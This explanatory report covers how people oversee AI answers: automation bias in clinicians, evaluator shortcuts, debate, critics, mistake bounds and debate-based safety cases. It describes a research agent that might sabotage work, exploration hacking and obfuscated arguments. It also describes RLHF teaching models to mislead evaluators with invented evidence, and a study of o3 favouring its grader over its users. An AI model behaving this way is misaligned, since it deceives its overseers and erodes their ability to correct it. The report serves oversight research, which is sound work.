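| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists were much more accurate than less experienced ones, but even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right.

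These radiologists received no training in handling AI errors for the experiment. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. In this trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

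Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in gave average scores of 84.9% to the first group and 73.3% to the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the bad advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, it must have lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

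Doctors in the trial were still vulnerable to false advice after 20 hours of training, but all 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups the same false advice.

Some evidence suggests that making doctors think about their trust in an AI is not enough to make them better at judging its answers. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* compared doctors who did a trust-calibration exercise with doctors who did not, and found no difference in diagnostic accuracy. Those who did the exercise still overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise gave them no feedback showing that they trusted the AI too much, so they practised a judgement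 without learning whether it was right.

Medical knowledge seems to offer more protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, who used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made members of the public more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker, though still present, in people with clinical training. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation.

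This agrees with the results for the experienced radiologists and for Jones's participants, who resisted false answers best on questions they felt sure about. Clinical experience was not randomly assigned, so experienced doctors may differ in other ways. But the pattern suggests that an overseer with a limited training budget should consider spending it on teaching the subject, or on hiring people who already know it, before paying for a general course on AI errors. This is difficult because AI systems increasingly answer questions on subjects that few people know well enough to judge the answers.

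Cues about ChatGPT's accuracy helped doctors in a later trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations alone or with two cues. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other was a traffic light for each case, based on the average accuracy rating from three models of different families. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

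The cues mainly helped doctors decide which cases to check more closely. They may work less well on natural errors. Researchers had put these errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason to expect three other models to make them too. When several models naturally make the same mistake, as Kohli's nine judges often did, the light could be green for a false answer.

### The shortcuts evaluators take

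When evaluators lack the knowledge or time to check an answer, they rely on how it looks. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed this over three rounds in *Plausibility as Failure*. Three academic researchers judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. The first questions were about real events, later ones were about everyday problems, and the last were about things that did not exist.

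The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, one chatbot wrote 386 words and another wrote 1,551, but the longer answer was not correspondingly better. Evaluators paid more attention to references in the second round, but often counted them instead of checking whether they were genuine or relevant. They also rarely objected to irrelevant material. One chatbot planned a mid-May trip to Japan around cherry blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be gone.

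A second shortcut was to answer several specific questions with one overall impression. The first-round form asked separately about correctness, depth, relevance, bias and other qualities. Evaluators often confused these qualities, for example by marking an answer down for correctness when they wanted more detail. Some gave good scores alongside critical comments. An overseer who trained a reward model on the correctness scores would be rewarding general polish instead of correctness.

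In the last round, one answer corrected a false premise but was still misleading. The prompt asked what had changed in a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly said that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway, drawing on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported the problem. They may have relaxed because the correction made the answer look careful.

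The evaluators became more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds, but their judgements did not necessarily become more accurate. The study cannot measure learning because it had only three evaluators, and both the questions and the forms changed between rounds. It is better evidence of which shortcuts people take than of how common they are. Fatigue may also offset the benefits of practice, as it might have for the contractors in the pilot by Kirchner and colleagues.

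Flattery seems to be another way to bypass an evaluator's judgement. In the transcripts Jones and colleagues analysed, it was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Participants who scored highly on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking were the best at resisting.

### Debates, critics and other help

Overseers can also help evaluators judge answers, for example by setting up a debate so that the evaluator hears a case against the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with human debaters who could read a story that the judges could not. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer.

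Those ten points came from the format and don't measure the effect of experience. A judge who hears many debates may learn to ask for quotations and to notice when a debater avoids a question, which would help with any debater. The judge may also learn the habits of particular debaters, which would help little with new ones. The debaters are practising too, so accuracy could rise because they explain the truth better, or stay flat while the judge improves because they become harder to judge. To measure the judge's progress, an overseer would have to give experienced and new judges the same recorded debates.

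An AI critic gives the evaluator a list of possible faults in an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported that people who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), critics caught more bugs in computer code than human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

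The harm done by invented faults depends on how often answers are wrong. Suppose 90% of answers are right, and a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will raise 80 justified objections and 270 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of its objections will be justified. If the evaluator can dismiss two-thirds of the false objections without dismissing any justified ones, 47% of those left will be justified. An evaluator who can't tell the two kinds apart may start to ignore the critic, or defer to it and reject 270 right answers.

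The kind of help people get affects how they use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave human raters an AI assistant for checking facts, which made them more accurate overall. But raters relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. The doctors in the traffic-light trial also saw a kind of verdict, and they benefited on average. Following a verdict is a good policy as long as it is right more often than the evaluator would be. Evidence is safer when the assistant and the answer may share an error, because the evaluator can still notice that a source contradicts the answer.

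### A training protocol

An overseer can build a training programme from the AI errors they have found. Suppose they have 200 errors, 40 of each of five kinds: false citations, missing proof steps, miscalculations, omitted facts and answers to a different question from the one asked.

1. **Keep some errors back.** The overseer sets aside all 40 omissions and ten errors of every other kind for testing, which leaves 120 for training.
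2. **Add right answers.** Each error gets a partner that is right and looks similar in length, style and difficulty. Some partners should be surprising, so that evaluators learn that strangeness is not proof of error.
3. **Ask for a commitment.** Evaluators give a verdict, a probability that the answer is right, and the step or source that decided the matter for them.
4. **Give feedback at once.** Evaluators then learn the truth, see exactly where a wrong answer fails, and see why a suspicious-looking right answer holds.
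5. **Practise at the working error rate.** The last sessions contain about as many errors as the evaluators will meet in their jobs.
6. **Repeat in small doses.** The overseer later slips known errors into ordinary work, and removes any that pass before anyone relies on them.

Bahner and colleagues found that trainees learned only about the kind of failure they had seen, which supports training evaluators on varied errors. Natural errors that evaluators accepted should be better material than invented ones, because small models trained on planted mistakes often missed natural ones. However, the experiments with people all used planted errors or assigned positions, so this advantage is an inference. The overseer should also choose errors that an evaluator could have found, because an error that would take a specialist a week to detect teaches evaluators only to be suspicious.

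Step 3 addresses participants who opened the right instrument readings without taking them in. Having to write down what they found in a source makes it harder to skim past it. The written record also lets the overseer spot lucky verdicts, in which the evaluator rejected a wrong answer for a fault it didn't have.

There is little evidence on when to give feedback. Jones and colleagues gave it right after each conversation, and Bahner and colleagues gave it after each 20-minute unit. Feedback changed behaviour in both experiments, but neither compared different delays. Immediate feedback is a sensible default because evaluators can still remember why they accepted the answer. In ordinary work, they may not learn the correct answer until months later, and showing them the reason they wrote down in step 3 could partly make up for the delay.

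The error rate on the job matters because people may keep using a threshold for rejecting answers that they learned in training. If half of all answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, an evaluator should reject an answer when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong answer than from a right one. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the evidence has to be nine times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. An evaluator who kept the first threshold would then reject many right answers.

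To measure how much training helps, the overseer should train a random half of the evaluators first and give everyone the same test of unseen answers, once soon after training and again some weeks later. Overall accuracy is a poor score, because an evaluator who accepts everything is 90% accurate on a test with 90% right answers. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts were generally less accurate on tasks with planted errors than on error-free ones, which a single average would have hidden. Scoring hits and false alarms separately shows what has changed, as in this invented example.

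| Group and test | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all errors | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Trained, new errors of familiar kinds | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Trained, errors of the unseen kind | 60% | 28% | 0.84 |

Training doubled d′ for the kinds of error the evaluators had practised. On omissions, which they had never practised, the hit rate rose ten points only because they had become more suspicious of answers in general. Short tests need a small correction, because an evaluator who catches all five errors and rejects none of 15 right answers would otherwise have an infinite d′. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds one half to each count and one to each total. This evaluator's hit rate becomes 5.5/6, the false alarm rate 0.5/16, and d′ about 3.2.

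None of these experiments tested a full programme of this kind, which would use exposed errors from a language model, hold back whole categories of error and test people again weeks later. An overseer who runs one should therefore treat it as an experiment and be ready for a result like the last row of the table. More practice on the same material would be a poor response to that result. If suspicion has risen too far, the overseer can tell evaluators how often answers are wrong and what each kind of mistake costs, which addresses the threshold directly. If evaluators still can't recognise omissions, the overseer can give them a checklist of facts that every answer must cover, or send those answers to someone who knows the subject.

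## How many mistakes an overseer needs in order to learn

Evaluators improve by finding out what they got wrong, but each mistake may do harm before anyone discovers it. An overseer would like to know how many mistakes an evaluator must make to become reliable. Online learning, a branch of computer science, gives exact answers for simplified cases. In its basic model, a learner makes a prediction, finds out whether it was right, and adjusts before making the next one.

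### The halving algorithm

Suppose an overseer has listed ten warning signs in AI answers, such as a citation without a page number or the phrase "by a standard argument". Some of the signs are bad, meaning that an answer with one is wrong, and the others are harmless, but the overseer doesn't know which. The right rule is to reject any answer with at least one bad sign. Each sign could be bad or harmless, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate rules.

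Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes a way to find the right rule called the halving algorithm.

1. The overseer keeps a list of every rule that fits all the answers checked so far.
2. When a new answer arrives, each rule on the list votes to accept or reject it, and the overseer goes with the majority.
3. When the truth comes out, the overseer deletes every rule that voted the wrong way.

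For example, 768 of the 1,024 rules reject an answer with two of the signs, so the overseer rejects it. If the answer turns out to be right, both signs must be harmless, and only 256 rules remain. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, because the overseer follows the majority and the majority was wrong. Halving 1,024 rules ten times leaves one, so the overseer makes at most ten mistakes, no matter how many answers it judges. For N rules, the limit is log₂ N.

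The majority vote makes a large difference. Sutherland and Hu (2025), in *Online Learning*, a set of lecture notes, compare it with following any single rule that fits the evidence so far. A mistake then rules out only the rule that the overseer was following, so the guarantee for 1,024 rules is 1,023 mistakes instead of ten. (Weighted majority is a more forgiving relative of halving, for cases where even the best adviser is sometimes wrong.)

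Like the weighted majority bound, the limit of ten holds even if an opponent chooses the answers. An AI that looked for the evaluator's weak spots could make the ten mistakes happen sooner, but it could not cause an eleventh. But the limit does not determine when the mistakes will happen. As Littlestone points out, a learner might see the same example many times before meeting one it cannot yet handle, so a long run of correct verdicts does not guarantee that an evaluator has finished learning.

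The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The right rule is on the list. If an eleventh sign also matters and nobody has thought of it, the overseer may end up deleting every rule.
- The list is finite. Sutherland and Hu give the example of a cut-off on a continuous scale, where an opponent can always choose a point between the known cases and cause another mistake. If the overseer knows that the cut-off is one of 100 values, the limit is six.
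- The right rule stays the same.
- The overseer can survive every mistake.
- The overseer discovers every mistake, from a source that is always right.

### Mistakes that nobody exposes

The last assumption is the hardest to meet when errors are convincing. Littlestone's bound still holds if the overseer updates the list only after mistakes, so nobody has to confirm the correct verdicts. But an undiscovered mistake leaves the list unchanged, so the overseer can repeat it. If each mistake has an independent 5% chance of being discovered, it could take an average of 200 mistakes to discover the ten that the overseer needs. If one kind of mistake is never discovered, there is no limit to how many times the overseer can make it.

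Wrongful rejections are especially likely to go unnoticed. If an overseer accepts a software patch and it fails, someone will probably notice, but nobody learns whether a rejected patch would have worked. Computer scientists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because only someone who bites into an apple finds out whether it is good. *Apple Tasting* (2023) and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) both study learners who learn the correct answer only after making one of two possible predictions. An overseer could reject a harmless kind of answer forever, so overseers should check some rejected answers too.

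Overseers might prefer to err only by rejecting right answers. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this choice for a checker that learns to judge each step of an AI's reasoning. They note that the AI can often try again after a wrongly rejected step, but may build further errors on a wrongly accepted one. However, a checker that is not allowed to accept any wrong step can make far more mistakes in total while learning, and allowing it one false acceptance can prevent arbitrarily many false rejections.

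Suppose answers come in 1,024 kinds, and only one kind is wrong. An overseer who must never accept a wrong answer has to reject each kind until someone confirms that it is right, which can lead to 1,023 false rejections. An overseer who is allowed one false acceptance can accept every answer until one turns out to be wrong. That answer identifies the bad kind, so the overseer makes only one mistake.

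Balcan and colleagues also found that a checker learns best from answers the AI writes in response to the checker's own verdicts. A checker trained only on records of an expert at work may wrongly reject a step the expert would have accepted. The AI then tries something else, which may contain a kind of error that rarely appears in the expert's records. In the worst case, this raises the rate of false acceptances by a factor that grows with the complexity of the possible rules.

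### The low-stakes condition

An exposed mistake can keep doing damage until the overseer acts on it. Suppose the overseer in the first example updates the list of rules only after every 100 answers. The same mistake could then happen 100 times in one batch. The overseer still removes at least half of the rules after any batch with a mistake, so at most ten batches can contain mistakes, but the maximum number of mistakes rises from ten to 1,000.

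Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each mistake costs. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, and n the number of decisions an AI makes before its developer can retrain it on the results. The condition is that

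ρ × n

is small compared with the total value at stake. If one decision can lose at most 0.01% of that value and the AI makes 100 decisions before retraining, 1% is at risk. In the halving example, ten bad batches could then cost at most 10%. Retraining after every ten decisions would cut these figures to 0.1% and 1%. But if a single decision could lose 5%, 20 bad ones would lose everything before the first retraining.

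The 1% applies to one period between retrainings. If retraining changed nothing and every decision was as bad as possible, the losses over 100 periods would add up to the whole value. Christiano's goal is therefore also for the AI's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a well-behaved model, to grow no faster than ρn√T. Four times as many decisions would then only double the shortfall, so the average loss per decision would halve.

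Christiano argues that ordinary training can achieve this if the reward accurately measures how good each decision is. The AI may do badly for a while when it meets new kinds of questions, but developers keep retraining it on those questions, and its mistakes in the meantime do little harm because each decision has low stakes. The mathematical proof covers only simple models, but he expects large neural networks to behave similarly. He also warns that low stakes do not guarantee safety. If people cannot understand what an AI is doing, thousands of small changes could make things worse without any single change being alarming.

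Convincing errors undermine Christiano's argument, because retraining on a reward that favours them reinforces them, however often the developer does it.

### Debate and continued training

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to get accurate rewards from judges who know less than the AI. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person judges the argument, and the winner earns a reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a source of training rewards.

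The judge doesn't have to check the whole answer. Suppose one debater defends a proof with 30 steps. Its opponent picks the step it considers weakest, the first debater defends that step with a more detailed argument, and the opponent picks a weak point in the new argument. They continue until the disputed point is simple enough for the judge to decide. In ChatGPT's failed proof of First Proof problem 2, an opponent that had found the flaw could have pointed to the false claim about V, leaving the judge only one lemma to examine.

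*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, typically for about 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

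The developer would have to establish four things:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates that well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays below an agreed limit after release.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Continued training is meant to secure the third point. After release, the agent's answers and actions still go through debate, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results. If new tasks cause new errors, or the agent behaved well in training only because it expected a test, the debates should expose the bad behaviour and retraining should reduce it. As an extra check on papers, a version of the model trained to find faults debates each one several times, and the company uses a paper only if it passes every time.

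The fourth point depends on how many errors sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are wrong, or ten on average. That may be acceptable if sabotage requires 50 coordinated errors, but not if it requires five. Resetting the data centre matters because an agent that could coordinate across runs would have 50 errors to work with after five runs.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, it might never raise a certain objection, to keep people from learning about it. Another is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with realistic computing power. They hoped that a newer form of debate would solve the problem of obfuscated arguments,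 but had no reliable method for dealing with exploration hacking.

### When one mistake is too many

Continued training cannot prevent irreversible harm, because it corrects an error only after the error has happened. Suppose each of 1,000 independent decisions has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. On average, 99.9% of the decisions would avoid disaster, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Retraining also would not stop a dishonest AI that saved its first lie for a major decision, because there would be no earlier lie to correct.

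Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on possible actions before the agent takes any of them. This moves some of the mistakes to a stage where they do no harm, though Buhl and colleagues say it would solve only part of the problem.

Another proposal is for the AI to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most online learning methods try everything and see what works. This fails if one untried action leads to lasting success and another to disaster, and the AI can't tell them apart beforehand. In their model, the AI can instead consult a mentor who shows it what to do, such as a doctor supervising an AI surgeon.

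Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, in the worst case, an AI that asks a mentor for help at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The proof divides possible situations into many groups, where advice about one group doesn't help with the others. An AI that rarely asks will get no advice about most groups and will have to guess.

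The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor when a situation is too unlike those it has had advice on. Over time, the rate at which it asks approaches zero, and so does the risk it adds beyond the mentor's own.

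An overseer with a complicated task is unlikely to see requests become infrequent soon. One bound on the number of requests over T decisions grows roughly as T^((4m+1)/(4m+2)), where m is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is about 100,000 requests in a million decisions with one feature, and about 720,000 with ten.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from avoiding disaster to doing the job well. The AI's average performance approaches the mentor's even when some actions are irreversible and nobody can reset the environment.

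Convincing errors are also a problem for this approach. A false proof can differ from a sound one by a single sign, so an evaluator that measures similarity by appearance would treat it as familiar and not ask the mentor. The mentor also has to be reliable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no safe mentor.

### What a fallible judge costs

Halving assumes that the overseer eventually learns the truth, but an AI that trains through debate learns only what the judge decided. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much harder this makes learning.

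In each round of the model, one debater, the Proposer, answers a yes-or-no question. It then exchanges arguments with a second debater, the Responder, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, and they don't know in advance which arguments will persuade the judge. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the judge decides.

Let d be the number of mistakes the debaters need if the judge always applies the right standard, and k the number of rounds in which the judge errs. Lechner and colleagues proved that some problems then require a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer key with k errors, a problem that takes d mistakes with a perfect key takes only about

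k + √(kd) + d

mistakes, apart from constant factors in the last two terms. If d is 10 and k is 100, this comes to about 142, while d × k is 1,000.

The proof uses a simple example in which the debaters face the same question in every round. If the true answer is no, the judge says no whatever they argue. If it is yes, exactly one of 40 possible arguments will make the judge say yes, and the debaters don't know which one. They can present two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they can try all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, they make ten mistakes and then know the true answer.

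If the judge fails to recognise the decisive argument the first 100 times it comes up, the debaters cannot rule out any argument until they have presented it 101 times. Presenting all 40 that often takes 2,020 rounds. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each of the 40 arguments is equally likely to be the decisive one, every strategy averages at least about 505 mistakes over those rounds. A judge who errs less than 5% of the time can therefore leave the debaters wrong about 25% of the time.

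The errors do so much damage because few of the verdicts contain any information. Debaters usually learn from a "no" only that they haven't found the decisive argument, if there is one. A judge who errs on exactly the rare verdicts that would have settled the question can undo hundreds of rounds. With an answer key, every round is informative, so 100 errors spoil only 100 rounds. In this example, one look at ground truth would have settled the question.

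A judge's random errors are less harmful than systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. In another of Lechner's examples, the true answer is the same in every round, and a reliable judge hearing randomly chosen arguments gives the right verdict 75% of the time. Debaters who follow the majority of past verdicts will average fewer than nine mistakes, however long they continue. But if something misleads the judge into the wrong verdict in a third of the rounds, only 50% of all verdicts are right, and the debaters can do no better than guess. If the judge's verdict were instead reversed at random in a third of the rounds, about 58% would still be right, and the majority would eventually be right too.

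Convincing errors caused by an evaluator's blind spot are closer to systematic errors. If a judge repeatedly dismisses a sound objection because it looks like a technicality, the debaters will learn to stop raising it.

### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Lechner and colleagues found problems that debaters can learn when they cooperate but may not learn when they oppose each other, even though debate is supposed to work because the debaters are opponents.

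In one example, the judge always gives the right verdict on one special question, whatever the debaters argue. The true answer to every other question is no, but the Proposer can lose even when it gives that answer, because it doesn't know which argument the Responder will fail to refute. Debaters who share the goal of answering correctly make at most one mistake, because they answer no to the other questions and learn the answer to the special one from the judge's first verdict on it.

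An opposed Proposer tries to limit how many debates it could lose in the worst case. It cannot guarantee losing fewer than half, because the ordinary questions might be the only ones that come up. By that standard, a Proposer that ignores earlier verdicts and always guesses at random on the special question is as good as any other. If the special question comes up in every round, that Proposer is wrong half the time.

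The example shows that doing as well as possible against the worst opponent does not guarantee learning the truth. Opposed debaters may still succeed, since a sensible Proposer would notice the verdict on the special question and use it.

How developers score the Responder also matters. Nobody can refute a right answer with a perfect defence, so a Responder may face debates it cannot win. If the developer scores the Responder only by its worst-case losses, every strategy scores the same, including one that never challenges a false answer. Lechner and colleagues instead count only losses the Responder could have avoided. In one of their examples, this reduces the average number of mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

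Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But their cooperating debaters already want to give true answers, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. A developer who cannot tell which answers are true can reward the pair only for the judge's verdicts, and two AIs that share this reward could earn it by working together to persuade the judge of a false answer. An opposing debater would at least have a reason to point out the error.

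## Whether error discovery keeps pace with persuasiveness

Retrained checkers, practised evaluators and opposing debaters all help overseers find convincing errors, but the errors can become harder to find as they do. Kirchner and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their sneaky prover's mistakes grew subtler from round to round. Overseers can tell whether they are falling behind only by comparing how fast convincing errors accumulate with how fast people expose them.

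### A model of undiscovered errors

Let C be the number of new convincing errors each week, d the weekly discovery rate, and S the number of convincing errors that nobody has discovered. Each week, C errors join the stock and d × S leave it. The stock stops changing when these two numbers are equal, so it settles at

S = C / d.

Suppose evaluators judge 1,000 answers a week, first from an older model and then from a more accurate and more persuasive one.

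| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per week | 100 | 50 |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 90% |
| New convincing errors per week | 50 | 45 |
| Weekly discovery rate | 10% | 5% |
| Undiscovered errors in the long run | 500 | 900 |

The newer model makes half as many mistakes and adds slightly fewer convincing errors each week. But the number of undiscovered convincing errors ends up 80% higher, because each takes about 20 weeks on average to discover instead of ten.

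An overseer who counted only exposed errors would get the opposite impression. People expose 50 errors a week while the older model is in use. Suppose the older model's errors keep their 10% weekly chance of discovery after the switch. Fifteen weeks later, people expose only about 34 errors a week, although the number of undiscovered errors has grown from 500 to about 586. Exposures eventually recover to 45 a week, still fewer than before.

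Discovery keeps pace if d does not fall by a larger proportion than C. With 45 new convincing errors a week, overseers would need a discovery rate of at least 9% to keep the stock from exceeding 500. If people ask the newer model twice as many questions, the stock doubles to 1,800 unless the discovery rate also doubles.

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 45 of the older model's 50 weekly errors are easy to find, each with a 30% chance of discovery per week, and five are hard, each with a 1% chance. The number of undiscovered errors then settles at 150 easy ones and 500 hard ones. Nine in ten discovered errors are easy, but more than three-quarters of the undiscovered ones are hard, so an overseer who studied only discovered errors would learn little about most of the errors that remain.

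### False acceptance before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of whether training raises the false acceptance rate. They trained two small open models further with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after that training.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to evaluate each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

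The rewards used in training imitated human judgement. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Training the model made evaluators approve 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

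| Task and reward | False acceptance rate before RLHF | False acceptance rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the stock model, if the number of wrong answers stays the same, these increases raise the number of convincing errors added each week by 50–62%. The discovery rate would have to rise by the same proportion to keep the stock from growing.

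Training also changed the kind of wrong answers the models gave. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions, which included some made-up statistics, more believable. Its arguments were also more consistent, while the original sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained coding model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic than the original's, and some passed every test the student evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain their errors.

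When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actually being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the experiment

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its training code. For the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. After training, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

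The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so they could not check whether a quotation was real. In the earlier formula for the average reward, p·a + (1 − p)·f, the model could do little to raise its accuracy p, so almost the only way left to increase the reward was to raise the false acceptance rate f.

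Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy was considerably lower. But it did not decline during training as it had in their replication of the original experiment, so the missing text was not the only thing that had mattered.

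This is good evidence that the original set-up exaggerated the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. But Fluri, Chandna and Carroll did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the repaired model's false acceptance rate is unknown. An increase in accuracy from 49% to 72% cuts wrong answers from 51 to 28 per 100. If evaluators had accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers at the start, they could accept up to about 85% at the end before the number of convincing errors rose.

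The programming result has fewer known problems. The experiment's code truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Fluri, Chandna and Carroll said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products. They object to treating this experiment as evidence of how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

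In a published reply, the original team said that popular training software often truncates long texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

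The reply is a reasonable defence of studying evaluators with limited information. But the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the truncation, so its percentages are a poor guide to the effects of RLHF at a well-equipped developer. They are more useful as a warning about questions a model cannot answer and whose answers its reward cannot check.

### Later training and the grader's wishes

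Errors could also become harder to discover if training teaches a model to prioritize what its grader will accept over what its users want. The model's errors would then likely be ones the grader misses. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this shift in priorities in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training.

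A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to please its users behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. The experimenters therefore gave the model false beliefs that set them apart. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If f is one of the styles, the measure of grader-seeking is

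(share of code in style f when the grader prefers f) − (share of code in style f when users prefer f).

A model that ignores both preferences scores zero, and one that always sides with the grader scores 100 percentage points. The experimenters also tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

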